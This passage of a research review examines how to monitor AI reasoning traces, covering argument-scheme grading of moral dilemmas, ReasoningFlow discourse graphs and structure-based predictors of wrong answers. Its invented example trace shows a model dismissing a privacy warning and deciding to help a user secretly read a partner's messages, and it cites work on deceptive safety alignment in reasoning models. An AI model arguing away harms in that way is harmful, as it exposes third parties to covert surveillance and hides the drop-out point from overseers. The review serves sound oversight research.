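| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Summary | 0.75 | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Full | 0.83 | 11.3% | 23.0% |
| Mistral Large | Prompted | 0.74 | 12.8% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | Prompted | 0.71 | 50.6% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 0.79 | 54.8% | 37.5% |

Claude and Llama account for about two thirds of the failures. Llama's result is partly an artefact, because it often left out the tags meant to mark its answer and the software then treated its whole response as reasoning. Claude's average score matches DeepSeek's because almost all of Claude's failures were of two kinds. Its defence as a whole was insufficient in 51.1% of gradings, and it failed on grounds for at least one question in 22.5%. Llama had the same two weaknesses, at 29.8% and 46.9% respectively.

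When challenged, every model gave relevant replies in more than 99.5% of gradings, but these replies seldom resolved the challenge. Even the seven models that rarely failed got only about half marks for the sufficiency of their whole defence.

Henselmans and colleagues traced the weak defences to hedging. Weak and strong defences were about equally long, with medians of 738 and 767 words. But answers with weak grounds used words like "might", "perhaps" and "could" about 13 times per thousand words, compared with 9 in the rest. Phrases of doubt such as "I think" and "unclear" appeared in 27% of answers with weak grounds and 19% of the others. Judges found that the model had contradicted or abandoned its original argument in only 2.1% of gradings. More often, the model narrowed its claim when questioned.

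The researchers compare this to an arguer who avoids commitment whenever a difficulty arises. But saying "might" can also be honest, especially about dilemmas chosen for their ambiguity, and the grading doesn't distinguish evasions from fair concessions. The researchers tried to separate the two by searching for explicit concessions such as "you're right", but 96.7% of the defences had none.

Arguments failed at similar rates across all the common schemes, and grounds was the weakest criterion for each of them. Knowing whether a model argued from values or from a rule is therefore little help in predicting whether its argument will hold up.

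### Reasoning and justification

Across all eight models with readable reasoning, answers defending the private reasoning scored higher than answers defending the public justification on almost every criterion. The exception was the relevance of individual answers, where both were close to perfect.

The differences are small, at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The detailed scores include exceptions to the abstract's claim that the advantage holds for every model and criterion. For example, GLM's justifications scored higher on overall sufficiency, 0.55 to 0.54.

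Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models list trade-offs more freely when they aren't writing for a reader. A simpler possible explanation is that a model could see more of its own writing when it defended its reasoning. The researchers pasted that reasoning back into the conversation alongside the answer, but the model could see only the answer when it defended its justification. They did not run the comparison that would separate the two explanations, although they found that longer reasoning brought no larger advantage.

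### When the scheme changes

Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned different argument schemes to the reasoning and the justification in 441 of 1,600 pairs (about 28%) across the eight models with readable reasoning. For each of these models, the schemes differed on at least a fifth of the dilemmas.

Two schemes account for most of the change between the models' reasoning and their justifications. Value-based practical reasoning was the most common scheme in both, but its share fell from about 72% of the reasoning to 67% of the justifications. The share of argument from consequences doubled, from about 8% to 16%. When a model's reasoning used value-based practical reasoning, its justification used the same scheme 81% of the time. The figure was 51% for all other schemes together and exactly 50% for argument from an established rule.

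In the doctor example, the reasoning might start from a duty to protect life, while the answer warns that the wife could fall ill. Henselmans and colleagues call this shift rhetorical recoding. They suggest that a model presents its case in whatever form is easiest to defend in a short text, which favors consequences because they are concrete and easy to explain. If they are right, someone who reads only the answers will overestimate how much models reason from consequences.

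This shift makes it harder to follow a harm from a trace into an answer. A trace may treat a policy as a rule ("this isn't allowed"), while the answer mentions only what could go wrong. The same concern may have survived as a warning about consequences, even though the rule no longer appears. An analyst who looked for drop-out points by matching schemes between trace and answer would therefore raise many false alarms. Merging schemes into broad families, as Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues did for *Question Time*, would avoid some of them but also hide the shift that the study found.

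How much of the 28% is real depends on how consistently Claude labelled the texts, which Henselmans and colleagues didn't measure. Their figures allow a rough comparison with human annotators. Because one scheme is very common, two labels drawn at random in these proportions would match about half the time. The observed match of 72% therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. In the studies of *Question Time* and EthiX, two trained people labelling the same arguments reached kappas of 0.39 and 0.52. A labeller as inconsistent as those pairs could produce all 441 changes even if no model changed its argument. Claude is probably more consistent with itself than two people are with each other, so some of the changes are likely to be real, but their number is unknown.

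Random errors would not double the share of arguments from consequences, so the direction of the shift is better evidence than its size. But a systematic error could, because a labeller asked for the most prominent scheme may tend to choose broader schemes for longer texts, and most models' reasoning was between 1.5 and 5 times as long as their justification.

Another study, which checked its labels better, found a similar result. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 versions of a dilemma about whom a self-driving car should save. Some prompts asked for reasoning before the decision and others for an explanation after it. A labelling model sorted the reasons into those based on outcomes and those based on duties or rights, and scored an F1 of 0.82 against human annotation of a sample. Reasons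 based on outcomes were more common by 5 percentage points before the decision and by 23 points after it. However, asking for reasoning first also made models save the larger group more often, so the two sets of reasons were partly about different choices.

A single label per text also hides any changes within it. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models reason about moral questions in four steps, and a fourth model scored each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories. The theory with the most points changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time, and about one trace in six kept the same leading theory throughout.

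The top theory's lead was often narrow, though. It typically got about 35 points, so a small difference in scoring could change which theory came first. Huang and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.86 between the model's scores and those of human checkers, where 1 is a perfect match. But giving every theory 20 points, without reading the text, would score 0.82 against a human who had divided the points 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0. Their finding is a good reason to label traces step by step, but the exact rate of switching is uncertain.

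### How far the judges agreed

Henselmans and colleagues report that, in the last phase, their two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed. This figure doesn't cover the scheme labels, which a single model assigned. People reviewed the 352 gradings in which the judges disagreed about a failure, but the study reports no human check of the scheme labels. An earlier version of Claude often disagreed with the human labels in the EthiX tests, so a check on at least a sample seems necessary.

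Even for failures, the 89.6% agreement overstates the judges' reliability, because most models rarely failed. For Claude and Llama, which failed about half the time, the judges disagreed on 29% and 30% of the defences. That implies a kappa of roughly 0.4, about the same as for the *Question Time* annotators.

Claude chose the questions for every model and also graded itself. Its harsh marks don't seem to be a quirk of self-assessment, because GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences on overall sufficiency at nearly the same rate. But GPT-5.4 used the same questions, which Claude had written, so this check doesn't test whether they were the right ones.

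### Encrypted and summarised reasoning

The researchers could read the reasoning as written for only four of the seven models with a reasoning channel: DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen. Claude and Gemini returned summaries. GPT-5.4 returned encrypted reasoning, so the researchers left the model out of every comparison involving reasoning or schemes.

The companies' current documentation describes similar limits. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought, and a different model writes the summaries. Newer Claude models leave out even the summary unless a developer requests it. They may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, which could rule out the method the researchers used for Mistral and Llama. OpenAI doesn't expose raw reasoning either, but offers summaries for some models. Google provides "thought summaries" for Gemini.

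A summary may be enough to identify the main scheme of a text. Gemini's summaries and the four full traces gave almost the same rate of scheme changes, between 20% and 23%. Claude's rate was much higher, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Claude changed its argument or the summarising model altered it.

A summary of a trace is close to useless for locating where a safety consideration drops out. In the invented trace about a partner's messages, the privacy objection disappears because of one short guess, that the partner "probably wouldn't mind". A summariser could easily omit that guess as a minor detail, or join the objection to the decision with a "but" that wasn't in the original. An annotator would then be marking up links that the summariser made. Sentence-level work on traces therefore requires models whose full reasoning is available, unless the developers do the work themselves.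 Even a full trace may not accurately show how the model reached its decision.

### Harmful requests

The study has no data on unsafe completions. Its dilemmas have at least two defensible answers, and nobody in them asks the model for help with something dangerous. Before sampling, the researchers removed scenarios that regularly triggered content filters, which are probably the ones closest to harmful requests. The study therefore can't show whether a weak defence predicts an unsafe answer, or whether it would predict one better than a classifier that reads the content.

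The grading would also reward the wrong thing in some cases. A model's confident defense of helping a stalker could score well if its claims were believable, relevant and well supported. A model that began to express doubt about its decision under questioning could lose marks for hedging, even though a safety researcher would hope to see that doubt.

A good defence of a verdict is also weak evidence that the model will stick to it. In a companion paper, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, the same three researchers (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) placed nine models in simulated jobs, such as monitoring a factory for chemical leaks, where the model had to act or wait for a human. They found that rewording a scenario without changing the morally relevant facts could change how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points.

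### Unanswered questions as a marker

Critical questions could still help locate a drop-out point if an analyst looked for the answers in the trace. Asking the model afterwards would show little, since these models gave a relevant reply to almost every question. The analyst would name the scheme of each argument in the trace, list its critical questions, and note which sentence raises or answers each one. If the model decides to help while a question about harm is still open, the last sentence that dealt with the harm is the likely drop-out point. This proposal follows from the method, but the study doesn't test it.

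In the trace about the partner's messages, the second sentence answers the side effects question, and the third is a reply to it, an argument from popular practice that couples often share their phones. The questions that *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* lists for such an argument are whether the practice is widespread enough, whether its popularity makes it right, and whether it might be flawed anyway. No later sentence answers any of these, so the marker goes on the third sentence, which is also the drop-out point in the argument map.

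However, the standard questions miss the most obvious flaw, because none of them covers whether this particular couple shares a phone. An analyst would have to adapt the questions to the case, as Claude did in the study's second phase, and the result would depend on how well the analyst adapted them.

The fourth sentence, about the user's peace of mind, is also hard to annotate. It is an argument from positive consequences, so annotators have to ask whether there are also bad ones. One appears earlier in the trace but is dismissed on a guess, and without a rule for whether that counts as an answer, two annotators could easily disagree.

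Counting the open questions wouldn't work, because only the questions about harm matter here, and for an ordinary request even those can safely stay open. Chang and Chang propose dividing the number of critical questions answered by the number that apply, as part of a score for reasoning in general. The trace about the messages answers only one of the five questions for practical reasoning, but a trace about a soup recipe might answer none and still be fine. To decide which open questions matter, the analyst has to know what the request is about, so the marker depends on a judgement of content before any analysis of structure.

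## ReasoningFlow: reasoning traces as discourse graphs

To find out whether a trace ever answers a question about harm, an analyst has to know which sentences depend on which. ReasoningFlow represents these dependencies by turning a trace into a discourse graph, where the nodes are steps and the edges are labelled links between them. Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea in a short preview, *ReasoningFlow*. In a longer paper of the same name, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) revised the labels, measured how well people agree on them, and used language models to draw graphs of 1,260 traces.

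### Why existing schemes don't fit

Rhetorical Structure Theory and argument mining grew out of work on finished texts, such as news articles and essays. Lee and colleagues see two problems with using them on reasoning traces. First, writers of finished texts seldom stop to check their own work, so the older schemes have no good label for checking, which reasoning models do constantly. Second, a finished text can state its claim before its reasons, but a model writes its trace from left to right without going back to edit, so each step can depend only on earlier ones, much as in improvised speech.

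Trees are a further obstacle because the links in a rhetorical tree never cross. Lee and colleagues would have had to delete about 43% of the links in the ReasoningFlow graphs to follow that rule. Earlier tree-shaped schemes for traces treat whole paragraphs as steps, so a single sentence about harm in a paragraph of planning would be lost.

ReasoningFlow's main link, "infer", covers relations that Rhetorical Structure Theory separates, such as cause, explanation and condition. Lee and colleagues merged them because a checker would test them all for correctness in the same way. ReasoningFlow also has nothing like Walton's argument schemes, so "this would hurt her" and "this would please the user" can both enter the graph through the same kind of link. The graph shows that a step was used, but an analyst has to read the step to learn what kind of reason it gives.

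### Labels for steps and links

The user's text gets the label Context. The model's own steps get one of eight labels:

- Planning: what to do next
- Fact: outside knowledge that doesn't depend on the question or on earlier steps
- Reasoning: something new derived from earlier steps
- Restatement: a repetition of the question or of an earlier step
- Assumption: a premise that the model marks as possibly untrue
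- Example: a concrete case of a general idea
- Reflection: an opinion or feeling about an earlier step
- Conclusion: an intermediate or final answer

Fourteen labels for links fall into four groups.

| Group | Link | Runs from | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | infer | a premise | what follows from it |
| | execute | a plan | the step that carries it out |
| | restate | a statement | its repetition |
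| | elaborate-fact | a general fact | a more specific one |
| | exemplify | a concept | an example of it |
| Plan | proceed | whatever motivates a plan | the plan |
| | verify | a step | a plan to check it |
| | decompose | a broad plan | a part of it |
| | backtrack | a plan | an alternative plan |
| Reflect | positive, negative, uncertain | a step | an opinion about it |
| Validate | support | a statement | a later one that independently reaches the same result |
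| | attack | a statement | a later one that contradicts or corrects it |

Every link runs from an earlier step to a later one. Annotators should link each step to the smallest set of earlier steps that gives enough information to derive it, usually one or two.

Because of the forward rule, an attack link in ReasoningFlow runs from an earlier statement to the later one that contradicts it, whereas in an ordinary argument map it runs from the objection to its target. As a result, ReasoningFlow has no link for an earlier objection that counts against a later decision. The preview had no support or attack links, and Lee and colleagues added them in 2026 to capture agreement and disagreement between distant steps.

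### From text to graph

The automatic version works in three stages. The first, segmentation, uses simple rules to split the trace into paragraphs and a language model to split the paragraphs into steps. Most steps are sentences, but the model splits a sentence if its parts do different jobs. In the second stage, a model labels all the steps at once. A separate prompt then picks out the conclusions, because the model sometimes marked none.

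In the third stage, a model takes one step at a time and names the earlier steps that lead into it. It can choose only from the links allowed for that kind of step. For example, a "positive" link can lead only to a Reflection. This method spares the model from listing every possible pair of steps, of which a 450-step trace has about 100,000. Labelling the whole collection cost about $2,600, or roughly $2 per trace.

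In an invented example, a user says that a recipe for 4 people takes 6 eggs and asks how many eggs 10 people would need. The model writes: "First I'll work out the eggs per person. 6 divided by 4 is 1.25, which looks too low. Let me redo it. 6 divided by 4 is 1.5. So 10 people need 15 eggs."

| Step | Text | Label | Links leading in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user's question | Context | None |
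| 1 | First I'll work out the eggs per person. | Planning | proceed from 0 |
| 2 | 6 divided by 4 is 1.25, | Reasoning | infer from 0, execute from 1 |
| 3 | which looks too low. | Reflection | negative from 2 |
| 4 | Let me redo it. | Planning | verify from 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 6 divided by 4 is 1.5. | Reasoning | infer from 0, execute from 4, attack from 2 |
| 6 | So 10 people need 15 eggs. | Conclusion | infer from 0 and 5 |

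Following the "infer" links backwards from step 6 shows that the answer depends on step 5 and the question. The wrong sum in step 2 is not a premise of anything, so it counts as unused.

Step 2 still affected the trace, because it looked wrong and prompted the check that produced step 5. A reader who follows every kind of link backwards from the answer also reaches step 2, so whether a step counts as used depends on which links the analyst follows.

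### How far to trust the graphs

To test whether people can apply the labels consistently, Lee and colleagues annotated 31 traces by hand, with two annotators working separately on each. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.885 for step labels and 0.919 for links, far higher than the kappas of 0.39 to 0.72 in the studies of argument schemes.

Several things made the annotation easier. The annotators were four of the paper's authors, who knew what each label was meant to capture. They all used a segmentation that one of them had prepared, so they couldn't disagree about where a step began. The traces all came from one model, and every question was about maths, physics or chemistry, where it is fairly clear which line follows from which. This is less clear in a trace about whether to help someone read their partner's messages, which is much closer to the debates on *Question Time*.

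The alpha for links doesn't show how well annotators agree on links between distant steps, such as an early warning and a much later decision. The annotators' choices covered 122,630 pairs of steps, of which roughly 98% would have no link. Alpha corrects for the easy agreement on those pairs, but not for the distance between steps. Most links join steps that are close together, so two annotators can often agree by looking no further than the previous line.

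Models are less reliable than the human annotators. On the same 31 traces, the best model at drawing links, a Google Gemini model, reached an F1 of 0.646 and an alpha of 0.677. If its precision and recall were about equal, roughly a third of the links it drew were not in the human graph, and it missed about a third of the human links. It was also given the human segmentation, which made the task easier.

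Lee and colleagues also report a higher F1 for links, 0.869, which comes from comparing 30 of the machine's graphs before and after one person corrected them. This measures how much of the machine's work a reviewer will accept. Reviewers tend to leave a plausible link alone, even if they would have drawn a different one from scratch, and they can easily overlook a missing link. The traces also differed from those used for the first figure, with ten each from maths, science and debate questions. Lee and colleagues expect that annotation from scratch would give a lower score, so 0.646 is the better guide to whether the machine draws the links a person would.

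The difference matters a great deal for tracing a path. If four links connect a harm to the decision and the machine finds each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it finds the whole path less than one time in five. At 87%, it finds the path more than half the time. The true odds are probably better, because real graphs often have more than one path between two steps, but a missed link can still make a harm look ignored when it wasn't.

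Newer models at least produce similar graphs. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026), three recent models drew simpler graphs, without labels on the links, for the same maths answers. The graphs from any two models matched with an F1 of 0.92 to 0.95. But the comparison included no human-drawn graphs, so the models could share the same mistakes.

### Mistakes that lead nowhere

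Lee and colleagues used the graphs to follow mistakes through traces from three reasoning models, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The questions came from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A language model marked each reasoning step as correct or incorrect, and the graph showed whether the incorrect steps led to an answer. People checked 153 of the steps marked incorrect and found that about a fifth were correct.

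On average, 79.6% of the wrong steps never connected to the final answer. Another 6.0% connected to a correct answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. These averages weight six combinations of model and test equally, although the combinations range from 61 to 3,398 wrong steps. Pooling all 8,134 wrong steps gives similar results, with 82.8% never connecting to the final answer and 11.2% leading to a wrong one.

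Missing links could have inflated the share of mistakes counted as unused, so the researchers checked 30 of these mistakes by hand. The machine had missed a link in three cases. In twelve, the model had abandoned an approach, and in ten it had corrected the mistake. Three more depended on an assumption that the model later rejected, and the last two were irrelevant facts.

Replacing the Gemini models with GPT-5.1 as the annotator barely changed the share of mistakes that went unused in DeepSeek-R1's competition traces, from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share leading to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that most mistakes go unused is therefore fairly solid, but the estimate of how many lead to a wrong answer depends heavily on the annotator. Those mistakes may be the more important ones for a safety analyst.

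Steps corrected in the middle of a trace were right 84% of the time after the correction, compared with 64% before it, so in mathematics it is reasonable to trust the correction. An analyst tracing harm can't assume that the later step is better. "The partner probably wouldn't mind" also contradicts an earlier step, and in that case the earlier step was better.

Doubt in a trace is also a sign that the preceding step is more likely to be wrong. Steps were correct 78.1% of the time when the model followed them with approval ("that seems right"), 66.2% when it expressed uncertainty, and 45.6% when it made a negative remark. On the traces the researchers rechecked with GPT-5.1 as annotator, the order was the same, but the gap between approval and disapproval shrank from 29 percentage points to 15.

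If this carried over to harmful requests, a hesitant remark after a guess about the user's intentions would be a useful warning sign. Nobody has tested whether it does, and doubt about a calculation is different from doubt about whether to help. The results for debate questions are more encouraging, because models also expressed more confidence there about arguments that human raters considered strong.

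The graphs differ more between subjects than between reasoning models. Traces from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 have very similar patterns of steps and links, although different companies built the models on different base models. Traces about maths, science and debate questions form separate clusters. Debate traces often move from one plan to the next as the model works through a list of arguments, while maths traces contain more chains of deduction. So a pattern found in one model's traces about harmful requests might hold for other models, but findings from maths traces are less likely to apply to harmful requests.

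### Links in the text and influence in the model

These results concern what the text says, but a model may rely on earlier steps in ways the text doesn't reveal. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to measure this reliance. A language model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. The method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions for the words of each later sentence change.

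Lee and colleagues tested whether these influence scores could recover the links in their graphs. The scores did better than chance, but hardly better than linking each step to the few steps just before it. They then inspected 30 pairs of steps that had extremely high scores but no link in the graph. The graph was wrong in seven cases. In the other 23, the steps either had no connection in the text or were connected only through other steps.

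One explanation is that the model's computation doesn't follow the argument it writes down. Another is that the influence score is noisy. Bogdan and colleagues compared it with a second measure, based on deleting a sentence and letting the model continue many times. The average correlation between the two was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. If two measures of influence correlate this weakly, a poor match between one of them and the text doesn't show that the text is misleading.

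Liu and colleagues got a more favourable result with a different test. They first draw a graph in which each step's parents are the earlier steps needed to derive it. Then they make two comparisons. D₁ is the change in the model's predictions when it can see only the question and the parents instead of the whole trace so far. D₂ is the further change when it loses the parents as well. The share of the model's dependence that lies outside the graph is

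D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

For Qwen3-30B, an open model, this share was 18% and 20% on two sets of maths problems and 26% on questions that require combining several facts. The parents therefore accounted for 74% to 82% of what the model drew from its earlier steps.

The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues asked whether a score could pick out individual links, while Liu and colleagues measured how much all of a step's parents explain together. Parents are often the nearest steps, so closeness may also account for part of the higher figure.

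Liu and colleagues also removed every step with no path to the answer and had the model answer again. In eight of ten combinations of model and question set, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point, which supports the view that steps with no path to the answer are not needed for it. But they kept the remaining steps as written, and the removed steps may have shaped those. In the recipe example, deleting "1.25" would leave the answer at 15 eggs, even though the model checked its work because of that mistake. A harm consideration can likewise influence what a model writes next without being a premise of it. Detecting that influence requires resampling, or generating many continuations from that point. The tested models also wrote fairly short answers in neat steps, unlike the long traces of reasoning models.

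Safety-related reasoning may be linked to a model's decisions in some cases and not others. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), researchers inserted flawed steps halfway through chains of thought and tracked an internal signal for unsafe content. In harder cases, the signal stayed changed for several steps, which suggests the model had incorporated the flaw. In easy cases, the model corrected itself, and the paper concludes that the written reasoning mattered less to its decision.

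### Tracing an unused harm

No published study appears to have applied ReasoningFlow, or any similar graph, to traces about harmful requests. The closest work, *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026), labels sentences without linking them to each other. It uses a language model to find sentences that recognise a harmful intent, counting only those that also use that recognition to refuse, stop or redirect. The model's labels matched human labels 95% of the time.

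This is close to testing whether a harm consideration is used, but the judge assesses one sentence at a time, so it could miss a warning that leads to a refusal three sentences later. One qualifying sentence is also enough for the whole trace to count as safe, even if the trace contains a decision to refuse that is later reversed. Zhou and colleagues would detect the mismatch between that reasoning and an unsafe answer, but not the step where the decision was reversed.

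A graph could locate that step. Take the invented trace about the partner's messages, without the guess about shared phones and the closing reminder. Four sentences remain, with their original numbers:

| Sentence | Label | Links leading in | Links leading out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user wants to read their partner's messages without the partner finding out. | Restatement | restate from the request | None |
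| 2. That would invade the partner's privacy, and it may well be illegal. | Reasoning | infer from the request | None |
| 4. Knowing what is going on would also put the user's mind at rest. | Reasoning | infer from the request | proceed to 5 |
| 5. So I should explain how to do it. | Planning | proceed from 4 | execute to the answer |

Because the decision to help is a plan, an analyst has to follow more than the "infer" links. "Execute" links lead from the answer back to the plan, and "proceed" links lead from the plan back to whatever motivated it. That path runs through sentences 5 and 4 to the user's request and never reaches sentence 2, the privacy warning. Sentence 2 is therefore a dead end, like the wrong sum in the recipe, and it is the drop-out point. Sentence 1 is also a dead end, because annotators link later steps to the original request and not to its repetition. Dead ends are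 common, so someone has to read them to find the ones that concern harm.

In the full trace, sentence 3 answers the warning. ReasoningFlow would probably split it into a fact ("couples often share their phones") and a piece of reasoning ("so the partner probably wouldn't mind"), with an attack link from sentence 2 to the second part. If the analyst ignores attack links, the privacy concern looks unused, as it did in the shorter trace. If the analyst includes them, the path from the concern ends at the guess, so the drop-out point is sentence 3, as in the argument map. Running the search both ways would separate harms that a model ignores from harms that it argues away.

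A search that starts from the whole answer would find a false path back to privacy through the closing reminder. Starting from the decision to help avoids this, but someone first has to identify that step.

Two of the labels could also mislead the search. "Proceed" covers both plans that simply follow one another and plans that have a reason behind them. If an annotator linked sentence 2 to sentence 5 only because it came earlier, the graph would show an objection as a motive for helping.

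The Reflection label causes the opposite problem. According to the annotation guide, removing a Reflection should leave the reasoning complete. "This feels wrong" fits the label, but it may be the only objection in the trace. Labelling it a Reflection would treat the concern as dispensable before anyone had traced a path. An annotation guide for harmful requests would need a rule for such sentences.

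Repeated warnings are easier to handle. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which uses graphs to study why models reach wrong answers, merges steps that repeat each other into a single node. Doing the same with a repeated warning would leave only one set of links to check.

Even an accurate graph would flag some harms that the model was right to drop. In the check of unused mistakes, the most common reason they went unused was that the model had abandoned one approach for another. A model might consider giving exact doses of a drug, write that they could be dangerous, and switch to general safety advice. If the annotator links the warning only to the abandoned plan, the warning has no path to the answer, even though it prompted the switch.

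## Predicting a wrong answer from the shape of a trace

An abandoned plan is visible in a discourse graph, and several research groups have tested whether structural signatures like this predict how a trace will end. A structural signature is a pattern in the roles, order or links of steps that doesn't depend on the topic. Nearly all of these groups try to predict whether the final answer is correct, because maths, science and coding benchmarks come with answer keys.

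Longer traces tend to be wrong more often, so word count alone predicts wrong answers to some extent. Beating a classifier that reads the full text would be much stronger evidence for a shape-based predictor than beating word count, because the classifier can use structure and content together. Of the four main tests, only CoT2Graph's includes anything close to that comparison.

### Abandoned branches

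In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), Feng, Kempe and colleagues had ten reasoning models answer 300 competition maths problems and 198 hard science questions, 16 times each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then drew each trace as a graph and coloured the steps that belonged to failed attempts. The failed-step fraction is the share of all steps in a trace that belong to those attempts. If a model spends 5 of 20 steps on an approach it gives up, the fraction is 0.25. "Failed" only means abandoned, so a trace with a fraction of zero can still end in a wrong answer.

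The researchers compared the failed-step fraction with two simpler measures, trace length and the share of the trace that reviews earlier work. Hard questions produce both longer traces and more errors, so the researchers compared only answers by the same model to the same question. Correct answers tended to have lower failed-step fractions for all ten models in both subjects. For most models, correct answers also tended to have shorter traces and less reviewing, but Claude did better at maths when it reviewed more.

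The fraction also helped choose between answers. Each model wrote 64 answers to each of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 maths competition. Choosing the answer with the lowest fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5–13% over a random choice. The other two measures generally helped less.

Feng and colleagues didn't compare the fraction with a classifier that reads the full text. Claude read every trace to draw its graph, so its impression that an argument was going badly could have influenced how it coloured the graph. The researchers point out that Claude never saw the correct answers and was the weakest of the tested models at maths. They could check this directly by asking Claude which answer looks right and seeing whether the fraction predicts correctness better.

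In another experiment, they took traces that had ended in wrong answers, removed a failed branch and had the model continue from there. Removing the last failed branch raised the share of continuations that reached the right answer from 9.7% to 23.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 16.5% to 27.3% for gpt-oss-120b. An abandoned idea can therefore affect what a model writes next, even if no later step uses it as a premise. Liu and colleagues' test of removing unused steps could not have detected this effect.

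Some of the improvement may come just from giving the model another chance. Every trace in the experiment had gone wrong, and removing almost any late stretch gives the model that chance. The researchers didn't test this by removing equally long stretches that hadn't failed.

### Graphs without words

CoT2Graph, the system in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, turns a trace into a graph and uses the graph, without the text, to predict whether the answer is correct. First, a small language model reads each pair of steps and labels the link between them, for instance as inference, background or observation, with a score for its strength. On a sample of 95 links, its labels agreed with the majority label from two people and a Claude model with a kappa of 0.82. A graph neural network, which learns from nodes and the links between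 them, then makes the prediction. Its only inputs are each step's position and number of links, and the labels and strengths of those links.

The researchers tested it on science questions from GPQA, using traces from three small reasoning models. They compared it with a predictor that uses only length and with an earlier method that arranges the steps as a tree. These are the shares of traces for which each method predicted correctly whether the answer was right:

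| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

The graph is the most accurate in every case, but its lead over the tree is small. For the first model, the lead is 2.3 points, equal to the standard deviation of the graph's accuracy across random divisions of the data. The graph's accuracy also depends heavily on the labels on its links. Without them, it fell to 66.1% for this model, hardly better than using the number of steps alone.

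Adding numerical summaries of each sentence's meaning to the structural inputs lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 64.8%. The wording may still be informative, because the network had fewer than 400 traces to learn from and the extra inputs could easily have overwhelmed it.

The other comparison is more favourable to structure. The 7B DeepSeek model answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, five times each, and each method picked one of the five answers. CoT2Graph picked a correct answer 54.5% of the time, compared with 50.8% and 47.1% for two reward models, which score an answer from its text. But the researchers had trained CoT2Graph on the 7B model's answers to other MMLU-Pro questions, and they used the reward models without further training. A text classifier trained on the same answers would be a fairer comparison.

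CoT2Graph also shows that a similar network, given only the graph, recognised about two thirds of redundant steps but only about 8% of steps that were factually wrong or unsupported. A step's links can show whether the trace needed it, but not whether it is true, which depends on its content.

### Thought-trees for coding tasks

*Playing Psychic* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the structure of a trace predicts a wrong answer on programming tasks. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B predicted the output of programs, filled in missing code and translated code between languages. Harder versions chained two or three programs, so that the output of one became the input of the next.

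Language models arranged each trace as a "thought-tree", in which every segment continues, contrasts with or rephrases an earlier one. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted whether the trace led to a correct answer. Its inputs included not only the depth and branching of the thought-tree but also length, vocabulary and labels for what each segment does, such as planning or fixing a bug. The researchers trained it only on tasks with a single program.

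They compared the full set of inputs with length alone and with all the inputs except the tree features, but not with a classifier that reads the full text. Removing the tree features reduced accuracy in some settings. But length and variety of vocabulary were among the most useful inputs for the first two tasks, so a large part of the prediction doesn't depend on the tree.

Accuracy reached 89%, which sounds high until we compare it with always guessing the more common outcome. That guess would have scored roughly the figures in brackets:

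| Task and model | One program | Two chained | Three chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting output, DeepSeek-R1 | 88% (94%) | 75% (79%) | 73% (79%) |
| Predicting output, QwQ-32B | 89% (83%) | 77% (75%) | 74% (72%) |
| Filling in code, DeepSeek-R1 | 79% (69%) | 83% (83%) | 81% (84%) |
| Filling in code, QwQ-32B | 79% (51%) | 74% (87%) | 71% (91%) |

The classifier clearly beats guessing in three of the four single-program settings, most of all when QwQ fills in code. On chained programs, it in most cases does only as well as guessing or worse.

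Fang and colleagues also trained a version on tasks of all three lengths. On DeepSeek-R1's single-program output predictions, it was 94% accurate, but its F1 for incorrect traces was zero, so it didn't correctly flag any of them. A safety monitor could fail in the same way if unsafe completions are rare.

### A score built on Toulmin's roles

*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) scores traces by the roles of their sentences. (Chang and Chang's paper and a separate safety benchmark have the same short title.) Six of its eight labels are Toulmin's: claim, data, warrant, backing, qualifier and rebuttal. The other two, monitoring (such as "Wait, I need to be more careful") and evaluation (judging whether a result is right), come from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people supervise their own thinking. A sentence can have several labels or none.

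The score combines two parts:

TRACE = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence

State validity measures how closely each sentence's labels match an approved set. The approved sets are claim, data, warrant, backing and evaluation on their own, plus five pairs, such as claim with data. For each sentence, the program finds the best-matching approved set and divides the number of shared labels by the number of distinct labels across both sets. A plain claim gets 1, and a claim with a qualifier gets 0.5. A sentence with only rebuttal, qualifier or monitoring labels gets 0. State validity is the average of these scores over all sentences.

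Transition coherence depends on which labels follow each other:

½ × ((good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1)

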